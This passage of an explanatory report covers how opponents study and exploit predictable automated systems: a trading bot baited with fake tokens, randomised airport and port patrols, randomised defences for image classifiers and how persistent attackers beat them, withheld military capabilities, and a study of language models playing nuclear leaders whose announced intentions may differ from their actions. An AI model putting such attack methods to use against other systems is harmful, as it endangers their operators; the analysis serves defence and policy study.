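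The Block also reports that a pseudonymous developer, banteg, found that the attacker's contracts behaved normally in small test batches and left permissions open only in large ones. Blockaid, however, reports that even an early permission stayed open. In both accounts, the small trades baited the bot and let the attacker rehearse, since they confirmed that the bot would accept the fake tokens before the attacker tried for larger sums.

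The bot's operator could have seen these trades too, but each looked like a modest success. Profits were as poor a warning as KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were in the ring attacks. Blockaid says it flagged the attacker's contracts as malicious before the final withdrawal, but the bot kept interacting with them.

It is not known whether the attacker also practised offline. The attacker could have used a fork to check that the fake tokens and the final withdrawal worked. But if the bot's decision program was private, the attacker could have found out whether it would take the bait only by making live trades.

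Blockaid recommends that operators restrict their programs to approved tokens and contracts and limit the size of each permission. It sells software for this purpose, but the advice makes sense. If the bot had cancelled every unused permission as soon as a trade ended, the attacker would have had nothing to withdraw later.

Such limits have drawbacks for a bot like this one, which makes money by reaching opportunities before its rivals. Extra checks take time, and a list of approved tokens would keep it away from new and obscure ones, where some of the opportunities are. Its operator may have made the kind of choice Webster described, accepting some losses to keep the program simple and fast, but $7.5 million is a much larger loss than Timber Hill's.

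### When exploiting a program is fraud

Courts in Oslo and New York both acquitted people who had profited from a program's predictable response, but the courts applied different kinds of law. The Norwegian statute protects the prices that everyone in a market sees, so real trades can violate it even if nobody lies. US wire fraud law protects people from losing money or property through deception, so the brothers' case depended on whether they had made a material false statement.

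DL News reports that the defence compared the brothers' case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, whose conduct was closer to the Oslo case. In 2022 Eisenberg used large trades to drive up a price on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by smart contracts. He then borrowed about $110 million from the platform against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 a judge overturned the verdict.

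On the fraud charge, the judge found that Eisenberg had made no false statement to the platform. The market manipulation charges failed because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. US courts have therefore not settled whether someone who moves a price to exploit a program is manipulating the market, a question on which all five Norwegian judges agreed.

Whoever baited jaredfromsubway.eth might have a harder time in court than the Norwegians or the brothers. The fake tokens carried names such as "Wrapped Ether", the full name of WETH. If the bot relied on those names, a prosecutor could argue that they were material false statements. The attacker also took the money through a direct withdrawal, whereas Timber Hill lost money in trades at prices its own program had offered.

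A defence lawyer could reply that anyone may give a token any name, and that a careful operator would have checked which contract was behind it. No court has considered these arguments, since the attacker had not been identified when The Block reported on the case. The attacker would also find it difficult to claim the openness that helped the Norwegian traders, because some of the money went through Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace.

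It is also unclear what it means to deceive a program. A person who reads a false name may believe it, while a program only checks whether the input meets its conditions. The Oslo District Court said the traders had misled Timber Hill's program, although it convicted them of misleading the market. A court could instead ask whether the opponent had deceived the operator through the program.

That would raise the question of what the operator had agreed to. Operators can hardly agree to the consequences of a fault they do not know about, and an opponent who has studied the program may understand the fault better than they do. Another view is that operators accept whatever trades their programs make, since they wrote the rules and can change them. Kjøde raised the related question of whether Timber Hill had a duty of care when it let a machine trade, since its program had helped create the artificial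 prices. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company.

An operator cannot rely on the courts for quick protection. The Norwegian case ended about four years after the last trade, and the brothers' case took more than three and a half years. Trading on a venue whose rules forbid such conduct may not make operators safer, although Clarke's remark about regulated markets suggests it would. Oslo was a regulated exchange with a law against market manipulation, and the two traders were still acquitted.

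## Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) used to run their vehicle checkpoints on a predictable schedule. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved from road to road in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who kept a record for long enough could work out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date.

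In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, to choose checkpoints at random. That November they started using it for dog patrols in the terminals too. Its designers assumed that attackers would study the patrols before acting, and looked for the schedule that would work best against them. The design therefore already allows for an attacker who might learn ARMOR's probabilities from a copy.

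### Von Neumann's reason for acting at random

An opponent who knows how a player reasons can work out the player's next move. The mathematician John von Neumann saw that choosing at random prevents this, because the player doesn't know the move in advance either. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, like the guard robot's rule of tossing a fair coin to pick its gate.

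In 1928 von Neumann proved that this protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. If x stands for the operator's probabilities, y for the opponent's, and u(x, y) for the operator's average payoff, then:

**max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)**

On the left side of the equation, the operator commits to x first and the opponent gives the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so an operator who has found the best x loses nothing by letting the opponent see it.

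### One patrol and two terminals

Suppose one patrol can guard either of two terminals. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker at the first terminal and 5 at the second, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. The operator loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol guards the first terminal with probability p, the attacker gains an average of 10 × (1 − p) by attacking the first terminal and 5 × p by attacking the second.

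| Chance of guarding the first terminal | Average gain at the first | Average gain at the second | Gain of an attacker who knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best choice makes both terminals equally attractive to the attacker, so 10 × (1 − p) = 5 × p, which gives p = 2/3. If the first terminal were guarded more often, the attacker would choose the second, and if it were guarded less often, the attacker would choose the first. An even split ignores the difference in value and is just as bad as always guarding the first terminal.

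The police could publish the figure of 2/3, since an attacker who knows it can still gain no more than 3.33 on average, but they must keep each day's draw secret. An attacker who learned the draw every morning would gain 10 on a third of days and 5 on the rest, an average of 6.67. The police would then do better to guard the first terminal every day, which would limit the attacker's gain to 5.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for sensors that watch the routes through a network. If the attacker sees the actual sensor layout before choosing a route, randomising the layout cannot do better on average than using the best fixed one.

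### Committing first

ARMOR treats security as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The police lead by setting the probabilities of their patrols, and the attacker follows by picking the best target.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) point out in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the interests of police and attackers are not exactly opposed, because even a captured attacker may benefit from the publicity. The side that commits to a strategy first, the leader, can therefore gain an advantage, which it could not in a zero-sum game. In the paper's small invented example, the leader gets 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 by committing to a 50/50 mix of actions, because the follower then chooses a different action.

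The police also don't know who they are facing. ARMOR therefore considers several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, and solves this problem:

**choose the probabilities xᵢ to maximise Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ xᵢ Rₖ(i, tₖ)**

**where tₖ is the target t that maximises Σᵢ xᵢ Cₖ(i, t)**

Here xᵢ is the probability of arrangement i, for example checkpoints on roads 1 and 3, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chance of facing an attacker of type k is pₖ. If that attacker attacks target t under arrangement i, the payoff is Rₖ(i, t) to the police and Cₖ(i, t) to the attacker. The police choose the probabilities that give them the highest average payoff, given that each type of attacker will know those probabilities and choose the target with the highest average payoff for itself.

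With one type of attacker, a computer can solve this by taking each target in turn and finding the best probabilities that would make the attacker choose it. With four types and eight targets, there are 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations of choices. Pita and colleagues' solver avoids checking them all. It solved the airport's problem with four types within 80 seconds, while an older method could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

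Randomising can also make the attacker's calculation harder. Lin and colleagues show that finding the safest route past a known, fixed sensor layout is an easy shortest-path problem, while finding the best route against a random mix of layouts is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives less protection than NP-hardness suggests, because their shortcut found the attacker's best response in 992 of 1,000 small test cases.

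### ARMOR at work

The police estimated how much damage an attack on each target would do and how likely they were to catch the attacker there. ARMOR combined these estimates with traffic or passenger figures for different times of day, solved a separate game for each time slot, and drew a schedule at random using the resulting probabilities. The largest game had 784 possible arrangements of dog teams across eight terminals.

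Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint if they had information the program lacked. Too many changes would make the schedules predictable again, so ARMOR warned officers when they forced an unlikely arrangement or ruled out a likely one. Taylor and colleagues report that officers did not change the recommended schedules. Officers were less satisfied with the first dog patrol schedules, which were too detailed, so the researchers made them less specific.

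### What the evaluations could measure

By the model's own scoring, weighting the probabilities made a large difference. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday). But the scoring used the same damage estimates that ARMOR had optimised for, so the result shows how much weighting matters if those estimates are right. Taylor and colleagues tested one possible error by quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack. The best strategy did not change with one or three checkpoints, and changed slightly with two.

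The researchers also paid volunteers to play a game in which they tried to steal gold guarded by pirates, who stood in for the airport police. Some volunteers knew the exact probability that each place was guarded, and others knew nothing about the probabilities. ARMOR's method of setting the probabilities did better than equal probabilities in every version of the game. This is better evidence than the model's own scores because real people chose the attacks, but volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like terrorists.

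At the airport, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms and led to five arrests. One vehicle contained 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call the record encouraging but not conclusive. They give no comparable count from before ARMOR, and the police had since begun running several checkpoints at once with a larger budget, which would have increased finds under any schedule.

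The patrols are mainly meant to discourage attacks, and nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. Taylor and colleagues note that switching ARMOR off on some days for comparison would be impractical or unethical. Tambe (2012), who led the research group, adds that attackers do not cooperate in evaluations and that there is little data on real attacks.

Five years without an attack would be only weak evidence that random patrols work. Suppose an airport would suffer one serious attack every ten years on average, and the patrols halve that rate. The chance of five years without an attack would be 61% without the patrols and 78% with them. A single attack wouldn't settle whether the patrols work either. In November 2013 a gunman killed a security officer in one of LAX's terminals, but that attack can't be used to estimate how many other attackers had stayed away.

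### PROTECT and attackers who make mistakes

The US Coast Guard adopted a successor to ARMOR called PROTECT, which plans boat patrols around bridges, ferry terminals and other targets in a port. PROTECT started in Boston in April 2011, and the Coast Guard had chosen that port partly for its simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York followed in early 2012, and then Los Angeles and Long Beach.

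ARMOR assumes that attackers always choose the best target. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (2012), Shieh, An and colleagues describe a system that expects them to make mistakes. PROTECT uses a formula known as quantal response, in which Gᵢ is the attacker's average gain at target i:

**chance of attacking target i = e^(λGᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λGⱼ)**

If λ is 0, the attacker picks a target at random. As λ rises, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the best one. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 4 almost always picks the same target. Coast Guard experts thought the real value was between 0.5 and 4, and the researchers chose 1.5.

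This assumption changes the best probabilities. In the two-terminal example, an attacker who picks at random is equally likely to go to either terminal, so the operator should guard the more valuable one every day. The average loss is then 2.5 instead of 3.33, but it rises to 5 if the attacker has studied the patrols. With a λ of 0.2, the operator should guard the first terminal 78% of the time, which gives an average loss of 3.19. A perfect attacker would raise that to 3.9. Compared with 3.33, the loss is 0.14 lower if the assumption is right and 0.57 higher if the attacker is perfect.

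In simulations of Boston, PROTECT's schedule did better than one designed for a perfect attacker, across the range of λ that the experts had thought plausible. Its advantage grew when the simulated boat crews missed some patrols. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker tends to make several targets equally unattractive, so a missed patrol at any of them gives the attacker a better option.

*Beyond Best Response* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated attack on a 16-node computer network. Planning for an imperfect attacker raised the defender's score by up to 1.08 when the attacker behaved differently from the model, but lowered it by 0.12 to 0.24 against two kinds of attacker that usually or always chose the target that looked best.

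An opponent who can rehearse against a copy will probably make fewer mistakes than someone watching patrol boats from the shore. PROTECT's assumption that opponents make mistakes therefore suits a port better than it would suit a drone or a malware detector that opponents can test thousands of times.

The Coast Guard's own evaluation was favourable. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and crews visited valuable areas often on some days and seldom on others. Afterwards, no day had so few patrols, and crews visited the valuable areas consistently. A team playing terrorists judged the patrols a better deterrent than before, but Shieh and colleagues give no figure. Crews also began to report illicit activity, whereas there were no documented reports before PROTECT. But crews received better instructions at the same time, so it is unclear how much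 of this was due to the schedule.

Some staff doubted that the schedules were random, because no patrol began at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. This was normal: if each day's patrol is equally likely to start in any of 24 hours, about two hours will go unused over 60 days on average. Changing the schedule to fill those gaps would have made the patrols more predictable.

### When randomising does not help

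A mixed strategy can only combine the actions the operator has. If the airport had a third terminal, worth 8 to the attacker, that no patrol could reach, the attacker would gain 8 there whatever the patrol probabilities. Similarly, picking at random among several versions of KataGo helps only if each attack fails against at least one of them, but some of the program's faults survived retraining.

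An attacker may also learn the result of the day's draw. A driver approaching LAX can see a checkpoint on the road, and a lookout could tell an accomplice which roads are clear. ARMOR moves checkpoints during the day, so a sighting soon goes out of date. But in its model, the attacker chooses a road without knowing that day's draw. Shieh and colleagues leave the problem of attackers who watch patrols in real time for future work.

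Someone who watches for only a short time may misjudge the probabilities. In one week at LAX, the police never used one of five checkpoints during a particular shift, and the following week they made 14% of their placements there. An attacker who had seen only the first week might have thought that road was always clear. In the two-terminal example such errors can't hurt the operator, because the attacker gains 3.33 on average at either terminal. But if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, a mistaken attacker may choose a target that is worse for both.

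A predictable random number generator would let an attacker work out every draw in advance, as it would for the guard robot. An attacker who had the scheduling program, its inputs and its seed (the stored number that the random choices start from) could reproduce the police's schedule. Cryptographic generators are safer because they typically combine calculation with physical noise from the hardware, and both must fail before the output becomes easy to predict (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*).

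Ordinary statistical tests may not detect a tampered random number generator. Dahiya and colleagues changed one bit in every 64 that a common generator produced, and it still passed the tests that NIST recommends. They used the tampered generator to attack randomised smoothing, in which an image model classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The operator can use the votes to calculate how far an attacker would have to alter the picture to change the result. The tampered noise made that estimate wrong by a factor of up to 81. The tampering distorted the probabilities without making the draws predictable, so an operator has to protect the generator against both faults.

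### Randomised defences for learned systems

An operator can randomise between learned models much as the police randomise between terminals. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how often to field a hardened image classifier if the attacker has to prepare on a stand-in without knowing which kind is in use. For one of their attacks, on a large standard set of photographs, the fielded model got these shares of images wrong:

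| Attacker's stand-in | Operator fields an unhardened model | Operator fields a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Hardened | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An operator who always fields the hardened model should expect the attacker to use a hardened stand-in, which gives an error rate of 36.4%. Fielding the unhardened model 21.5% of the time lowers the error rate to 36.1%, whichever stand-in the attacker uses. The gain is tiny because the unhardened model does so badly against attacks prepared on an unhardened stand-in that the operator can rarely risk using it. Across 18 combinations of attack and image set, mixing the two models lowered the error rate in 11, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a mix of different defences might achieve more, but did not test one.

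Randomness can even make a classifier easier to beat if the attacker can retry. Suppose a classifier uses fresh random noise each time and recognises an altered image on 90% of attempts. An attacker who submits that image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A classifier with fixed noise would give the same answer all 20 times. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues found this effect when they tested randomised smoothing (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). At an airport, a failed first attempt usually ends in arrest, so the attacker can't try again.

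Lucas and colleagues also measured how much protection the randomness had provided. They tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. With DiffPure, the classifier labelled 88% of attacked images correctly when the noise was fresh each time and 67% when a single noise pattern was reused. Alternating between two patterns raised the figure to 83%, and using three worked as well as fresh noise. Some variation therefore helped, but most of the protection came from cleaning the image.

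*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a newer defence that avoids randomness for a similar reason. It is designed to mislead attackers who improve an image step by step by watching the scores a model returns. A random version would return one of two possible scores for each image. An attacker who knew this could repeat a query until both scores appeared, use the larger one as a reliable guide, and succeed with only about five times as many queries.

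An operator can prevent simple retries by calculating the "random" choice from the input and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same treatment. The attacker would then have to change the image slightly to get a new random choice. But an opponent who captures a drone could get the key along with the model.

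## Military behaviour withheld until war

A random schedule protects an operator whose opponent knows everything except the day's draw. An operator can also show one system in peacetime and fight with a different one. The opponent may then rehearse for years against an exact copy of the peacetime system and still be unprepared.

### Britain's foil strips

In 1942 Britain had a cheap way to blind much of Germany's air defence but chose not to use it. The method, called Window, was to drop bundles of metallised strips cut to about half the wavelength of a German radar, so that they reflected its signal strongly. Each bundle looked like a bomber on the radar screen, and thousands of them hid the real bombers. The main target was the Würzburg, a radar that directed anti-aircraft guns and helped guide night fighters. British engineers knew how it worked because paratroopers had brought back key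 parts of one from the French coast in February 1942.

But anyone who picked up the strips could copy them. Senior British officers feared that German bombers would drop them over England, where the radars were vulnerable too. German engineers had already invented the same strips, which they called Düppel, and their air force was hiding them for the same reason. The secrecy slowed German work on a defence, because few engineers were allowed to know about the problem.

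Britain first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. In the next three large British raids on Hamburg, all within ten days, losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%, although a thunderstorm contributed to the last figure. The attacks on Hamburg that summer killed as many as 41,000 people.

German fighter pilots began hunting bombers by eye over the target, helped by searchlights. Engineers modified the Würzburg radar to distinguish fast aircraft from slowly drifting foil strips, and a new night-fighter radar, the SN-2, used a longer wavelength that the existing strips hardly affected. Britain lost more than 5% of the bombers it sent to Berlin that winter. It found an effective countermeasure to the SN-2 only after a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake in July 1944 with a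 working set on board.

From March to July 1943, Britain lost 872 aircraft in 43 major raids during its campaign against the Ruhr, or 4.7% of those it sent. Over the four Hamburg raids, the rate was 2.8%. If Britain had used Window during the Ruhr campaign and its loss rate had fallen to that level, roughly 350 more aircraft would have returned. The real number would probably have been smaller, since German crews would have started adapting in the spring instead of the summer.

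The delay gave Britain time to improve its own night-fighter radar and enlarge its bomber force, so the surprise protected nearly 800 aircraft on the first night. During the same period, Germany sent much of its bomber force to Russia and the Mediterranean. When German bombers dropped their own radar-jamming strips over England in early 1944, the campaign killed about 1,500 civilians but achieved little militarily, and Germany lost 329 aircraft. The fear that Germany would copy the strips was a reasonable reason to wait in 1942, but a much weaker one by the spring of 1943.

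### Reserve modes in radar

Armed forces now plan for this kind of surprise by building reserve modes into many radars, radios and jammers, which their operators keep for war. A radar's mode includes its frequencies, the length and spacing of its pulses, and how its beam sweeps the sky. For example, a radar might use only 20 of the 30 frequencies its hardware can handle in peacetime. A jammer prepared for those 20 would have no effect on the other ten.

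Opponents use aircraft, ships and satellites to record radar signals, which they store in a library. A military aircraft carries a receiver that compares each incoming signal with this library, identifies the radar and helps select a way to jam it. If the signal isn't in the library, the receiver may report the radar as unknown or mistake it for another.

An operator can surprise an opponent with a reserve mode only once, because everyone in range can record it. The advantage lasts until the opponent has noticed the new signal, analysed it and sent an updated library to its aircraft. A commander who switches to the reserve mode to save one radar site may therefore leave the rest of the force without that advantage in a larger battle. The secret can also get out before anyone uses the mode. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, passed designs to the CIA for several years before his arrest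 in 1985.

In peacetime, stealth fighters such as the F-35 also often fly with small radar reflectors, which make them easier for air traffic controllers to see and prevent foreign radars from recording how they would look in war.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

A weapon cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine deters nobody because its owners have not yet announced it. Revealing a weapon can bring political gains, but it may also help the opponent defeat it.

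Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that whether a state reveals a capability during a long peacetime rivalry depends on how unique the capability is (whether the state could get the same advantage another way if the opponent countered it) and how well the opponent could respond. States tend to reveal a capability when they have a substitute for it and doubt that the opponent can counter it, and to conceal one that is unique and easy to counter. By this test, Britain had good reason to hide Window, because it had nothing else as effective and Germany could both copy the strips and adapt to them. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the added risk that a revealed technology will spread.

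Green and Long's main case is the US effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145*, a review of their article, that early Soviet submarines had to come fairly close to American shores because their missiles had a short range. Later missiles let the submarines operate from almost anywhere, but they stayed near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them from improving Western tracking. An opponent who learns of a capability may therefore respond in a way that suits the state that revealed it. War on the Rocks similarly counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successful American disclosures, which could make opponents doubt their own weapons and waste money.

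Holmes also points out that a state can reveal only part of a capability, for example by showing that a missile hits ships at a certain distance while hiding how it finds them. An operator could similarly show a drone striking a moving target without releasing its model. Opponents would learn that the drone works and get a short record of its behaviour, which is much less useful for rehearsal than a copy of the model.

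An operator who can replace software overnight can show one version and fight with the next. This may make concealment less important, but only if attacks prepared on the old version fail against the new one. Otherwise the new version is not a substitute in Green and Long's sense. Wu could replace KataGo's network whenever he liked, yet some of its faults persisted in later versions. The opponent may also be able to update overnight, which would shorten the useful life of each surprise.

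An operator with ten versions that fail in different ways can switch to a new one every few weeks and still have others in reserve. If the operator has only one good alternative, it makes more sense to save it for the most important battle.

### What a withheld model misses

A learned model is much harder to hold in reserve than a radar frequency. The frequency works according to known physics even if nobody has used it in war, but developers improve a model with data from use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that military software stays suited to how units fight only if they use it for a long time, and that Russia learns from every engagement of its autonomous drones. Developers get no such data from a withheld model, so when the operator needs it, it may be worse than the model it replaces.

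The operator can partly test the withheld model by running it on recordings from the fielded one. This shows whether it would have recognised the same vehicles, but not what would have happened if it had been flying the drone, because a different decision would have taken the drone somewhere else and given it different pictures. The recordings also show only how opponents behave against the fielded model, and their decoys and camouflage may look quite different once they start adapting to the withheld one.

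Holmes warns that a completely hidden weapon will probably perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Crews using learned systems also have to know when to trust them. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, note that people tend to trust technology either too little or too much, and recommend thorough training on how such systems can fail. A crew that has learned the fielded model's weaknesses may watch for the wrong ones after switching to the hidden model. Simulators would help, but every crew trained on the hidden model adds people who could reveal it.

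Tests can also reveal the withheld behaviour. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered US intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, and other governments presumably do the same. If each outdoor test had a 2% chance of giving an opponent a useful recording, the chance of at least one such recording would be 33% after 20 tests (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 64% after 50. Testing indoors or in simulation is safer, but leaves out some of the weather, terrain and interference that cause models to fail.

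Even if a withheld model stays secret, it may provide little protection if it learned from the same data as the fielded model, because it may share many of the same faults. For this reason, RAND's shelved models were each trained on a separate share of the data, although this made them somewhat less accurate. For example, an opponent might have ten attacks that work on the fielded model, each with a 20% chance of also working on the replacement. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack works is 89%. It falls to 18% if each attack has only a 2% chance of working on the replacement. An operator can estimate these rates in advance by having a team develop attacks on the fielded model and privately test them on the withheld one.

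The hidden model also has to reach the weapons. If the operator stores it on every drone in peacetime, an opponent who captures one may get both versions. The operator can encrypt the hidden version and send out the key when war begins, or send the whole model then, but either plan needs a working link when opponents are likely to be jamming. After the first losses, the opponent can start extracting the new model from captured drones. Withholding a model therefore protects an operator best at the start of a war, and soon gives no more protection than an ordinary update.

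### Directive 3000.09 and the demand for predictability

An operator who hides a weapon's behaviour still has to know what the weapon will do. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that these weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input.

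The policy allows reserve modes but makes them harder to develop and field. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt group, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Department of Defense also requires operators to be trained in what the system can do, and testers to examine each new operating state as directed.

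A withheld model could easily differ enough to need its own approval, so an operator who switched to it overnight without that approval would violate the policy. Testing and approving both versions in peacetime would avoid this problem. A deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the least familiar version would then go into battle with the least scrutiny. The policy also calls for weapons that developers can quickly reprogram to correct unintended behaviour. Developers can more easily meet the requirements for both approval and quick reprogramming when they make a small correction than when they replace the whole model.

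The rules may change soon. The White House memorandum gave the department 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revision appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Just Security argues that the definitions need tightening but not an overhaul. CSIS wants the update to cover command software that selects targets for many drones, as well as the drones. If it did, a hidden mode on a distant server would need review too, even though opponents would find the server much harder to capture than a drone.

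The law of armed conflict also depends on what commanders can foresee. They may attack only military targets, and must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot make that judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

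*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report on predictability by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes a system's consistency from people's ability to foresee its individual actions. A drone may recognise tanks as reliably in the field as it did in tests, but its commander still doesn't know which tank it will find or what will be nearby. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because armies use autonomous weapons partly for situations they cannot foresee in detail.

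### Predictable to the commander or to the opponent

A commander mainly needs to know the limits of a weapon's behaviour, such as where it may go, what it may attack and when it will stop. An opponent wants to know which choice the weapon will make within those limits, or which input will make it fail. The same weapon can therefore be predictable to one and not the other.

| Behaviour | What the commander can foresee | What an opponent with a copy of the fielded version can foresee |
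|---|---|---|
| The same route every day | The route | The route |
| A random choice among approved routes | That the drone will take one of them | The list of routes, but not the day's choice |
| A withheld model that the operator has tested | Its limits and its behaviour in tests | Little, unless it shares faults with the fielded model |
| An undiscovered fault in the fielded model | Nothing | How to trigger the fault, after enough rehearsal |

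Suppose a drone can reach its target by three routes, all of which avoid a village, and the opponent has one gun that can cover one route. If the drone always takes the same route, an opponent with a copy can shoot it down every time. If it picks a route at random, as the airport police did with their checkpoints, the opponent stops it a third of the time. The commander doesn't know which route it will take, but has checked all three and would accept any. Adding a fourth route, over the village, would lower the losses to a quarter of flights, so the commander has to accept more losses to keep the drone away from the village.

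Limits that protect civilians can also help an opponent who knows about them. A weapon that breaks off its attack after ten minutes is safer for civilians, but an opponent who knows the limit can hide until the time runs out. Rules that protect hospitals are public, so an opponent can park vehicles beside a hospital, although using it to shield them is illegal. Frequent updates involve a different trade-off, because they make an opponent's copy out of date but also leave commanders with a version they barely know.

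People who favour strict predictability can argue from rehearsal itself. A commander's expectations come from tests, which cover only the situations the testers thought of. An opponent with a copy of the system can spend months looking for the ones they missed. In the ring attacks on the Go program KataGo, the opponent could predict the result better than the program's owner. An opponent might use a similar fault in a weapon to make it attack the operator's own troops or civilians. A simpler weapon may be easier to dodge, but a miss is usually less harmful than an attack on people the operator never meant to target.

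Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive relies on testing and senior approval, but neither can rule out that an opponent will find a new weakness. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot check a reserve mode they do not know exists.

But a simple rule can also be easy to exploit. A weapon that always attacks the hottest object in an area is predictable, and anyone who knows the rule can divert it by lighting a fire. To foresee what the weapon will do, a commander therefore also has to foresee what the opponent will do, which is why the directive's reference to adaptive adversaries matters.

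How strictly to require predictability should depend on what the operator can enforce without the learned model. Ordinary code can keep a drone inside an area, end its mission after a set time and limit the number of attacks. Such limits have few drawbacks and can be the same for a hidden model as for the one on display. But ordinary code cannot guarantee that the model will tell an army truck from a bus. Strict predictability is therefore a reasonable demand for a weapon that chooses targets in a town, even if it rules out most learned models. It is harder to justify for one that intercepts missiles over open sea, where a mistake is much less likely to kill civilians.

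## Deterrence and escalation when a system's reactions can be studied

An operator usually wants to hide what an autonomous weapon will do next in battle, but may want the other side to know some of it in a crisis between states. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the likely consequences too severe, so it works only if the other side has some idea of what will bring a response. But an opponent who knows exactly what will bring a response also knows how far they can go without provoking one.

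Nobody has documented a crisis in which one state had rehearsed against a copy of the other's systems. The closest evidence comes from games in which people or language models play the two sides.

### RAND's wargame in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame RAND ran about a future conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all used many autonomous systems. An account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move.

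China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported China's decisions. The attack achieved little because China's carriers were not very modern and presumably did not rely much on Laoshi. The US and Japan then held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

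In the game, China followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The US and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

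RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It considers escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and very likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The US and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but this left them reacting to China's moves.

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Such a signal means more to an opponent who knows what the system does at each setting, which is one reason a state might want its rival to understand its systems.

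This was a single game, and it might have ended differently with other players. The forces in it did not yet exist, so people had to guess how future systems would behave.

### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

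On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

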